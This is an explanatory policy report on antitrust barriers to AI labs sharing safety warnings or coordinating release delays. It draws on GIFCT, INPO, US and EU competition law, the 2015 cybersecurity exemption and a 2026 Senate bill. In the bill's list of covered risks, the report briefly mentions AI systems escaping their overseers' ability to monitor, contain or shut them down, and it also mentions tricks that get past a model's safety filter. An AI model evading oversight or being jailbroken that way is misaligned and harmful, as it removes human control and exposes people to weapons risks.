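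1. One company finds a terrorist video, and its software computes a hash. Nobody can easily rebuild the video from the hash.
2. The company adds the hash to the database without any information about its users.
3. Other companies' software compares new uploads with the database.
4. When there is a match, the company that found it reviews the video and decides what to do under its own rules.

The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, covering about 408,000 distinct items. Sharing a hash does not oblige any company to remove anything, so each company keeps control of its own product.

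GIFCT activates a joint protocol when an attacker's own footage is circulating. It alerts every member, lets them add hashes of the footage, and informs the affected country's government. Two attacks show how long activation can take: the May 2022 shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, where a gunman killed ten people, and the May 2026 shooting at a mosque in San Diego, where two gunmen killed three. The activation times and counts come from GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) and its notice on San Diego (GIFCT, 2026).

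| US Eastern time | Buffalo, 2022 | San Diego, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | May 14, 2:30 p.m. | May 18, 2:42 p.m. |
| GIFCT activates the protocol | May 14, 4:52 p.m. | May 19, 11:18 a.m. |
| GIFCT ends it | May 15, 6:31 p.m. | May 21, 8:57 a.m. |
| Distinct images and videos added | About 870 | About 110 |

In Buffalo, the protocol began 2 hours and 22 minutes after the first shots, but members were already exchanging information and warnings by then. The streaming service Twitch had cut off the gunman's live broadcast within two minutes (Kramer, 2022, *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*). But viewers had made copies, and Twitch could not remove the ones on other companies' services.

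The Buffalo video probably spread less than a similar one from Christchurch in 2019, but the joint response was far from complete. Paul Ash, a New Zealand official who coordinated an international campaign against such videos, told RNZ (2022) that the Buffalo footage had not gone viral as the Christchurch footage had. He partly credited GIFCT's quick activation. Yet one link to the Buffalo video collected more than 12,000 shares on Facebook before the company removed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Internet trolls should not dictate the terms of public exposure to hate*. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, found footage still online days later. The 870 items are versions people made of the video, so they don't show how many people watched it.

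GIFCT acknowledged that the gaps arose partly because two systems it had announced a year earlier were not ready. They would have let members share hashes of web addresses and of attackers' manifestos in PDF form. Without the web address system, members had no shared way to flag a link to a copy hosted by a company outside the group.

GIFCT activated its protocol more than 20 hours after the San Diego attack, which the gunmen had broadcast in a call on Discord. Discord had joined GIFCT's board that year. GIFCT acts only on footage that is circulating, so part of the delay may have been the wait for a recording to surface elsewhere. The board must also formally decide to activate the protocol, a requirement poorly suited to warnings that are needed within minutes.

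In September 2025, GIFCT added an "incident advisory" for events that are still unclear, and another type of activation for attackers who were active online but made no footage. These let it send members information before it has all the facts. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 28 activations of all types in 2026 up to November 10, compared with 14 in all of 2025. The wider criteria may explain some of the increase. Staff at rival companies now practice working together every couple of weeks, which the processor companies never did. An AI lab could use something like an advisory to report an unexpected test result while its researchers are still checking it.

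Companies join GIFCT because none of them can stop a video from spreading alone, and because membership improves their standing with governments and the public. Sharing a hash costs them little. Of the $3.2 million GIFCT spent in 2025, about $216,000 went to incident response and the database. For years its founding companies paid for most of its work, while other members could benefit without paying. GIFCT made dues compulsory in 2025 to spread the cost more fairly.

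Collecting money from members is easier than getting them to contribute work. By the end of 2025, they had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes in the database. Nearly all of that feedback was favorable, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the other 98%. A company that acts on a poor hash has to spend staff time reviewing a harmless post.

Even a body that can activate a protocol in two hours can take months to agree on the legal terms for sharing a new kind of information. In 2025, investigators at GIFCT's members concluded that hashes were no longer enough, because a fingerprint of one video could not reveal how attackers moved between services. GIFCT drew up a new non-disclosure agreement to let them exchange other clues, but it was still waiting for members to adopt the agreement when GIFCT published its annual report in 2026.

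### INPO: inspections by other operators

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Before the accident, many utility managers had treated nuclear plants much like their other assets, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

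Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first in-depth account of how the industry then changed. The operators were hostages of each other because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so a well-run company had a strong interest in how its worst-run peer behaved.

Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator reports it to INPO, whose engineers decide whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. If so, they send all operators an account of the event and recommend what to do.

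INPO also inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like and can take ideas back to their own plants. They check, among other things, whether the plant has acted on earlier recommendations. INPO gives the plant an overall rating, which it shares with the company's leaders but not the public. Chief executives can learn each other's ratings at private meetings, so one whose plant is rated poorly has to meet peers who may know about it.

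A poor rating can also cost an operator money, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The operators own the insurer, so they would share the cost of an accident at a badly run plant.

Rees regarded the results as a surprising success for self-regulation. INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses the plants, also tightened its rules after the accident. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) reports that the NRC commissioned research in 1982 to help it evaluate how well companies managed their plants, but the industry resisted inspections of its management as too intrusive. In the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO instead, which gave the operators an expert inspector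 but also let them avoid government inspection of their management.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of this arrangement. INPO criticized its management privately for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure had some effect only after the shutdown, when INPO sent the company's board a scathing assessment and the top executives left.

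INPO would be a poor model for the first hours of an emergency, because its strength is checking months later whether companies acted on a warning. The operators also had less to fear from sharing than AI labs do, since AI labs sell to the same customers everywhere. Most of the operators sold electricity in separate territories when they founded INPO, so a better-run plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Georgia.

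### What needs a regulator or insurer behind it

Competitors can warn each other without an outside authority. GIFCT's members share hashes because doing so takes little effort and they all have the same problem, and ICASI's founders met for similar reasons. Getting a member to act on a warning is harder. FS-ISAC and GIFCT leave that decision to each company, while INPO sends inspectors back to check that a plant has acted. Plants heed the inspectors partly because the NRC can close a plant and the insurer can raise its premiums.

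Members can also leave GIFCT more easily than INPO. X (formerly Twitter), one of GIFCT's four founders, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work. GIFCT thanked it for its contributions but could not make it stay. A nuclear operator that left INPO would have to explain itself to its insurer and to the agency that licenses its plants.

Even the insurer's influence depends on the government, because US rules require nuclear operators to carry insurance. Otherwise, a company with a poor rating might go without it. An insurer could put similar pressure on AI labs only if the labs needed its coverage to operate, or if they faced damages too large to pay themselves.

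Regulators can also help by defining who is eligible to join. FS-ISAC can rely on a government's existing decision about which firms count as regulated banks, while GIFCT had to write its own criteria and check applicants against them. A body for AI labs, such as the Frontier Model Forum or the proposed AI-ISAC, would similarly have to decide who counts as a frontier developer. Strict criteria could exclude a small company about to release a dangerous model, but looser ones would give more people the chance to leak what members share.

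After the Buffalo attack, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, questioned Twitch, TikTok and the video site BitChute about their response. *The Buffalo Attack* reports that Ofcom decided against opening formal investigations, but BitChute later improved its safety measures after Ofcom raised concerns (Ofcom, 2023). This suggests that a regulator can get results from a company without a formal investigation, as long as the company knows that one is possible. In June 2026 Ofcom went further and ordered social media companies to have crisis protocols for surges of illegal content, according to *UK regulator orders social media firms to adopt measures*.

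Too much contact with a regulator could make companies less willing to speak. FS-ISAC keeps supervisors out of its members' channels and shares a member's information with government partners only with that member's permission. Similarly, INPO keeps its ratings from the public because plant staff are more likely to be frank with inspectors who won't publish what they hear. But this secrecy also meant that people living near Peach Bottom couldn't know what INPO had been telling the plant's managers.

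## What does antitrust law already allow?

US antitrust law lets competitors warn each other about security problems, and the Justice Department has approved plans for such exchanges since the 1990s. The law treats agreements to hold back a product much more harshly, even if the motive is safety. Two safety teams could share a warning and make such an agreement in the same phone call, so it matters exactly what they tell each other.

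### What makes an agreement illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has held since 1911 that the law covers only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which it normally reserves for obvious cartels. Customers can also sue for three times what the agreement cost them. A lab with millions of paying subscribers therefore has to worry about private lawsuits even if the government does not object.

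A company can't violate Section 1 without an agreement. A lab may delay its own model, and a rival that reads the announcement may independently decide to do the same. But companies can form an agreement without signing or even saying anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it with each other, but the Supreme Court still allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal and then went along with it.

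Courts judge agreements by one of two tests. Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good reason. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and most output restraints, in which competitors agree to produce or sell less than they otherwise would. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to keep it from depressing prices. They argued that federal officials had known of the program and approved of it. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorized.

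Most other agreements come under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, usually by proving that the companies have enough market power to cause that harm. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can respond that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. Such cases can take years, so even a company that expects to win may prefer not to contact its rivals.

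### How courts treat shared information

The leading case on information exchange is *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). Makers of gypsum board, which builders use for interior walls, called competitors to check whether they had really offered a customer the low price that the customer claimed. Eight companies made about 94% of sales. The Supreme Court declined to make such exchanges per se illegal, because sharing information can also make a market more efficient. It said that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most in judging an exchange.

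A federal appeals court developed this approach in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had exchanged detailed pay information for managers and technical staff. The employee who sued did not have to show that the companies had agreed on salaries, because the exchange itself could be the illegal agreement if it held pay down. The court considered an exchange more dangerous if the figures were current or future rather than old, if they identified individual companies rather than giving averages, and if they were kept from the public. It also looked at whether the companies met to discuss the figures.

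A private call between frontier labs has several of these features. There are few leading labs, and they would be discussing their own current or future models in confidence. But the subject of the call helps their case. Employers can learn from a salary survey how little they can get away with paying, whereas a method for blocking dangerous requests gives a lab no obvious way to raise prices or worsen its product, and may even lead to a better one.

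### Why safety is a weak defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and make bridges and buildings less safe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defense without examining whether the claim was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the engineers could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous and would have to ask Congress for an exception.

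This is a serious problem for labs that want to agree on a delay, because they would similarly argue that competition pushes them to release models too early and so they need to compete less. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing lost competition against safety at all. Another expected the rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation well enough. Both views can be right if the cooperation improves products without limiting what each lab can sell. A lab can argue that shared tests make models more reliable and customers more willing to buy them, which is a benefit to competition. Arguing that fewer people will die would be a weaker antitrust defense, even though it may be a better reason to cooperate.

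In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay equipment that reduced pollution from cars. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the claim. A joint pause by AI labs would differ in that it would hold back a dangerous product rather than a safer one. After *Professional Engineers*, however, a court might not be able to give that difference much weight.

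Safety standards have survived antitrust challenges because they can help customers compare products and encourage companies to make better ones. But a standard also shuts out products that fail it, and companies can abuse that power. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, safety rules that many state and local governments adopt as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted the code to permit its product. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and attend its meeting, where they defeated the proposal 394 to 390.

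The Supreme Court let the plastic maker's damages award stand. It also explained that companies can set standards lawfully if they rely on objective expert judgment and use procedures that prevent those with a financial interest from biasing the result. The Frontier Model Forum or another body could use such a process to publish a common test for dangerous cyber abilities. A rule barring labs from releasing models that fail the test would be legally riskier, especially if the labs wrote the rule themselves and it excluded a newcomer.

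### The 2000 and 2014 security precedents

The Justice Department uses a business review letter to state whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 1998 it issued two that cleared plans to exchange fixes for the Year 2000 problem, in which older software could misread dates after 1999. The closest precedent for AI labs is the letter in which the Department of Justice (2000) cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does technical research for the power industry.

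EPRI wanted energy companies to tell each other about flaws in the equipment and software they used, the results of security tests, and possible fixes along with any problems those fixes caused. It hoped to add reports of cyberattacks as they happened. The plan had several safeguards:

- All companies directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms.
- They would discuss only physical security and cybersecurity.
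- They would not exchange prices, capacity or future plans.
- EPRI would not recommend for or against any maker's products, and each company would make its own purchasing decisions.

The department found no threat to competition and thought the exchange might even help it by lowering security costs. It said only that it was "not presently inclined" to sue, and it reserved the right to do so if the program proved anticompetitive in practice.

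Some companies remained nervous, so in April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, issued their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies wrote that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They would apply the rule of reason, asking why companies were sharing information, what they shared and whether it was likely to harm competition. They gave technical examples, such as the digital signature of a malicious program or the address an attack came from, and contrasted these with prices, output and business plans.

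In October 2014 the Justice Department applied this reasoning to TruSTAR, a platform from the company CyberPoint, and again decided not to object. Members could use the platform to share data about attacks and work out fixes together, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform* (2014).

These precedents give labs good grounds for sharing attack data, but they fit a capability jump less well. EPRI's members had bought most of the equipment they were discussing and were not competing to invent it. In AI, the dangerous ability is in the lab's own product, which is often unreleased. The 2000 letter relied partly on a ban on discussing future product innovation, and a safety team reporting an unreleased model's test results would have trouble obeying such a ban.

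### The 2015 exemption

Agency statements do not bind state governments or customers who sue. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under its antitrust clause, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, private companies do not violate federal antitrust law when they give each other a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or help each other prevent, investigate or limit a cybersecurity threat. The Act also overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorizes.

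The definitions cover a broad range of ordinary security work. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator includes information needed to describe a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. A defensive measure can be a technique or device that detects, prevents or limits a threat to a computer system. If Anthropic finds a flaw in a browser or in its own servers, it can tell OpenAI what the flaw is and how to fix it.

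Warnings about a model's dangerous capabilities are harder to fit within the Act. "Our new model can write browser exploits" does not identify a specific flaw or attack, although a lawyer might argue that it describes a feature of future attacks. "Our new model can help to make a biological weapon" is plainly outside the Act because the threat is to people, not to a computer system. Even a trick that gets past a model's filter on questions about biological weapons may not qualify, since the Act defines a security control as protecting computer systems and the information in them. Just Security also concludes that the Act does not cover current AI risks.

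Congress also limited the exemption. Another part of the same title provides that the Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing a market or exchanging "information regarding future competitive planning". The Act does not require a lab to warn others about a serious flaw, or a rival that receives a warning to act on it.

The Act was still in force on December 8, 2026, but was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress extended it again, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. A House bill to fund the government until March 19 included an extension. The law had expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November 12. It lapsed again for several days in early 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The stalemate over renewal has little to do with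 antitrust. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, would accept a long renewal only with an added provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the law renewed through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

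If the Act lapses, companies remain protected for what they shared before it expired, under the U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019). In February 2026 Congress also made its renewal retroactive to the original expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. But a company deciding whether to send a warning during a lapse cannot know whether Congress will do that again. It would have to rely on the 2014 statement and the ordinary rule of reason, which should be enough for sharing a simple flaw and its fix.

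### What happened to the general guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how the agencies distinguished useful joint projects from disguised cartels. The guidelines included two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object. One was for collaborations with no more than 20% of a market. The other was for research collaborations that left at least three independent rivals able to do similar work. A project that included every leading lab would probably have failed both tests, so the guidelines were more useful to labs for explaining the agencies' reasoning than for offering protection.

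The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, with the FTC voting 3 to 2. They argued that the guidelines failed to account for new technologies such as AI and might create safe harbors with no basis in the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The agencies said in a footnote to their announcement that the 2014 cybersecurity statement would stay in effect, so labs kept the guidance most relevant to security warnings.

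Under new leadership, the agencies began working on a replacement. The Federal Trade Commission announced a joint inquiry in February 2026 and took comments until April 24. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that the agencies were still revising the guidelines as of July 1. In September a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In November several of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

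### How quickly can a lab get an answer?

A lab that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, as Just Security points out. Neither prevents a customer from suing. The department also publishes each request and its answer, which is a problem if the request describes an ability the lab wants to keep secret.

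The National Cooperative Research and Production Act was passed in 1984 to encourage joint research and now also covers some joint production and standard-setting. Companies with a written agreement can notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing it, without waiting for approval. A customer who later sues over something the notice covered can recover only the actual loss, instead of three times as much. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research under this law, even if the companies did not file a notice.

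This would suit two labs building a shared test for dangerous abilities, but it would not cover an agreement about when each may sell its own model, because the law excludes most restrictions on marketing and distribution. Just Security argues that the notice procedure will generally be useless for AI security work, which moves too fast for formal contracts. An unplanned call between researchers does happen too fast for a contract, but labs could sign a broad agreement on joint testing before they have anything urgent to discuss.

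The agencies moved much faster early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving all the necessary information. The Justice Department issued its first letter 11 days later, clearing medical suppliers to work with the government to get protective equipment to hospitals. In July it allowed Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about factories, capacity and supplies for making antibody treatments, but not about prices. Capacity is normally a sensitive subject, and EPRI had promised to keep its members from discussing it.

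| Route | Time | Protection | Main drawback for an urgent warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Often months | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to sue | The request becomes public |
| FTC advisory opinion | Often months | The commission or its staff gives an opinion on the plan | Customers can still sue |
| Cooperative research notice | No approval needed | Customers can recover only their actual loss | It requires a written agreement and excludes most limits on sales |
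| Expedited review of 2020 | Seven days once the request was complete | The same as a normal letter or opinion | It was only for COVID-19 |

Even a seven-day review would be too slow for a warning that a rival needs within three days. Labs could instead follow the example of the EPRI letter, in which the department approved a continuing program without asking to see each warning. They could seek approval for a permanent channel, with rules on who may use it and what they may discuss. The months of waiting would come before an emergency, and labs could then send warnings without asking again. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that there is more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Labs could also use voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, but these need a government sponsor.

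### The rules in Europe

The European Union's rules apply to American labs too if their conduct affects European customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices" that do so, which require less than an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's highest court held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. The court also presumed that a company which stays in the market uses what it has learned from a competitor. A lab that hears a rival's confidential launch date should therefore object clearly, even if it gave nothing in return.

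Article 101 exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. A shared safety test might well qualify. A delay by all the leading labs would be most likely to fail the last condition.

Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but it doesn't have to and rarely has. In 2021 it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to the carmakers' work on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. The Commission distinguishes between sharing a technical solution and agreeing to hold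 one back, much as American law does.

### Three messages from one lab to another

Suppose Lab A's new model has become much better at attacking software, and its safety team wants to contact Lab B. These three messages would carry very different antitrust risks.

**"Attackers can use this flaw to take over a server that runs AI agents. Here is a fix."** Lab A can send this message. The flaw is a cyber threat indicator and the fix is a defensive measure, so the 2015 Act protects sharing both while it is in force. Lab A must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, and both labs must store the message securely. If the Act has lapsed, the 2000 letter and the 2014 statement still strongly support Lab A's position. The two labs could also agree to release their fixes on the same day, as the makers of DNS software did, because a joint release protects both labs'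 customers and doesn't reduce what either lab sells.

**"Our unreleased model turned 70% of our test flaws into working exploits. We launch it on March 3."** This message combines a useful warning with a business plan. The test result is technical, but Lab B can also learn from it how strong a competitor's next product will be. The launch date is worse because it is the kind of future plan that EPRI promised to keep out of its exchange and that Congress left outside the 2015 exemption. Once Lab B knows the date, it could rush out its own model, or slow down if it has more time than it thought.

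Sending the date would not by itself be per se illegal, but it would be strong evidence if the two labs' launches later seemed coordinated. Lab A can avoid most of the trouble by leaving out the date and describing the result less specifically: "General improvements in coding can now produce models that write working exploits. Test for this before your next release." That is very close to the warning Anthropic could have given OpenAI in early March 2026. The 2015 Act may not cover such a warning, but it should be fairly safe under the rule of reason, particularly if it goes only to safety staff who keep it from product planners. Lab B loses little, because it doesn't need the date to know what to test for.

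Lab A should not tell Lab B, **"We will delay our model for three months if you delay yours."** If Lab B accepts, the labs have agreed to withhold products from customers, which a court could treat as a per se illegal output restraint. The labs might argue for the rule of reason instead, since courts hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright and sometimes accept limits that a legitimate joint project needs. Two labs testing their models together might defend a promise not to release them until the tests end in two weeks. A three-month pause with no joint project would be much harder to defend, and *Professional Engineers* would still be an obstacle to the safety argument.

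If Lab B refuses, there is no agreement and so no violation of Section 1, but Lab A could still break the law by asking. In 1982 the president of American Airlines called the president of Braniff and proposed that both airlines raise fares by 20%. Braniff's president declined and gave the government a recording. A federal appeals court held that such an offer could be attempted monopolization even though the other company had turned it down. The FTC also treats invitations to collude as unfair competition.

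The most awkward case is when Lab B doesn't answer the offer but delays its model anyway. It may have had its own reasons, but a plaintiff would cite the offer and ask a court to infer that Lab B accepted it, as in *Interstate Circuit*. Lab B should refuse promptly in writing and keep a record of why it later chose to wait. Making the offer in public isn't a safe alternative. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged slowdown pact, in a complaint built from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

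Lab A can lawfully delay its own model and publish the evidence that persuaded it to do so. It can also join Lab B in asking Congress to require a delay, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together even for a law that reduces competition.

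## Should Congress protect AI safety coordination from antitrust claims?

The 2015 cybersecurity exemption does not cover a warning about biological weapons, and no exemption covers an agreement to delay a model. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105), which would cover both. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, led the effort in the House. The bill could also make it harder to win lawsuits like the one four AI subscribers filed two months later over an alleged slowdown pact.

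### What the bill would protect

Companies could use the exemption only for six kinds of danger, listed in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. In plainer words, they are:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies, builds or uses an AI system in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. An AI system substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
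3. An AI system disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to have a significant effect on security or public health.
4. The people responsible for an AI system lose much of their ability to monitor it, contain it or shut it down.
5. An AI system improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any outcome above.
6. Outsiders can break into an AI system or copy it, and this either creates such a risk or benefits one of the four governments.

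An AI system only needs the potential to cause one of these outcomes, so a lab could warn others without waiting for proof.

The bill would protect two activities. Companies could exchange information or "assistance" about a covered risk without telling the government. Assistance includes software, data, hardware and staff, so a lab could send a rival both a filter and the engineer who built it. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before starting such a delay, they would have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a delay may last.

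Both activities must have an "exclusive purpose", though the bill allows up to "an insubstantial part" of what the companies do to serve another purpose. If someone sues, the companies must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. If it doesn't, it loses its own protection, but nothing in the wording removes protection from the company that sent the warning.

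The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, even if someone requested them under freedom of information law, so labs would avoid the publicity that comes with a business review letter. But the department could use a notice only to decide whether to go to court and to argue its case there, so it apparently could not pass the notice to government AI testers to help them prepare for the danger.

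The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their purpose. A court could also stop companies that did prove it, if the Attorney General showed that their plan would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, if American labs agreed to pause work on a cyber model, the government could argue that the pause would let a Chinese lab take the lead, which might create a covered risk.

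An earlier version gave the government more power. Latta proposed it on June 18 as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Latta's amendment, June | Bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| What labs could do about a delay | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate one | Coordinate or enter into an agreement |
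| Who receives the notice | The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| How the government could defeat the exemption | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive conduct | The Attorney General shows a court that the plan would probably increase the risks overall |

Under the June version, a lab could have followed every rule and still lost its protection if an agency later judged its conduct unreasonable. Few company lawyers would have relied on that protection. The July version is more reliable because a judge would make the decision.

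### A capability jump on a Friday

Suppose Lab A's safety team finds on a Friday that an unreleased model can coach a novice through the hardest parts of making a biological weapon. Lab B has publicly announced plans to launch a similar model on Wednesday.

Under the bill, Lab A could call Lab B's safety team on Friday evening and describe what it had found, even if its testers had not confirmed the result. Its staff would not need a contract or a legal opinion first, because Lab A's lawyers could have approved a short rule months earlier letting safety staff contact their counterparts about any of the six listed risks, which include biological weapons. This speed is probably the bill's greatest benefit. Such a warning is likely to be lawful already, but a lawyer who has to work that out on a Friday night may tell the team to wait until Monday.

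Under the new bill, Lab A could even mention its own launch date if Lab B needed to know it to deal with the danger. Unlike the 2015 Act, the bill does not exclude exchanges about future competitive planning, although it does rule out exchanges of prices and costs.

On Saturday, Lab A could send its test questions and an early filter. Lab B would need controls to keep this material away from its product planners. A large company might already have such controls, but a startup that had never received a warning might have to write its first policy that weekend.

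By Sunday, Lab B might be willing to delay its launch for two weeks if Lab A also held back its model. Under current law, this is the conversation lawyers most want to prevent. The bill would let the labs describe the risk and the two-week limit in a short notice, send it that night and begin the delay on Monday.

Lab A's lawyer would still have reasons to hesitate, the first being the purpose test. If Lab A's model was behind schedule, its sales staff might be delighted that Lab B would wait. An email saying so would help a plaintiff argue that the delay had a second purpose, and the bill does not define "insubstantial". Lab A could reduce this risk by letting only safety staff and lawyers negotiate, but its chief executive would probably have to approve a delay and would know how it would affect sales.

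Even a good defense may not end a lawsuit early. The companies would have to prove the defense, so a judge would usually want to see evidence before accepting it. Lab A could spend many months handing over internal messages even if it eventually won. To discourage disguised cartels, Schiff and Banks put the burden of proof on companies, but honest companies would have to meet it too.

The bill is also unclear about whether it protects talks that fail. It protects agreements to delay if the companies give notice before the delay begins, but labs that don't reach an agreement may never send a notice. Lab A could say the talks were an exchange of information about a covered risk, but a plaintiff could call them an unprotected attempt to make a deal. The safest course would be to send a notice before discussing terms, though that is when the labs know least about what to put in it. If two weeks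 turn out to be too short, they should also send a new notice before extending the delay, because the first one described a shorter delay.

Labs could also face antitrust claims for cutting off a customer they consider dangerous. If Lab A tells its rivals that a customer has been asking for help with a pathogen, they may all close that customer's accounts. The bill's sharing provision does not permit boycotts, and an innocent customer might claim to be the victim of one. Each lab should therefore review the evidence and decide for itself, as GIFCT members do with terrorist videos.

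The exemption would not cover a model that suddenly became much better at fraud or political persuasion unless it also created one of the listed dangers. A jump in AI research ability would count only if it created a substantial risk of another listed outcome, which may be hard to show in the first days. The exemption would apply only to federal antitrust law and to state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal law. It would not protect labs from claims over trade secrets or broken contracts, or from European competition law.

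### What happened in Congress

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese copying of American models. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, opens with that threat and never explains that companies could agree to delay their models. It also says companies must notify the department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and similar limits. Google is the only frontier developer the summary lists as a supporter. The list also includes the youth-led advocacy group Encode AI and Health-ISAC, through which health companies exchange security warnings.

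The defense policy bill offered a faster route because Congress passes one every year. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but that the exemption was dropped during negotiations.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and suggesting that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The essay made the politics harder, because a provision that senators had negotiated with little public attention now looked like a favor to the companies that wanted to slow down.

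Three days later, Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected the idea at a Judiciary Committee hearing. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026), which reposts a Politico report, describes their objections. Cruz accused the companies of trying to "lock in our monopoly status" by warning of catastrophe, and said they should stop if they were about to destroy the world. Hawley said he would never consent to letting "three or four" of the most powerful companies in history collude. Both are Republicans on the committee that normally handles antitrust bills, so their opposition matters more than their two votes alone.

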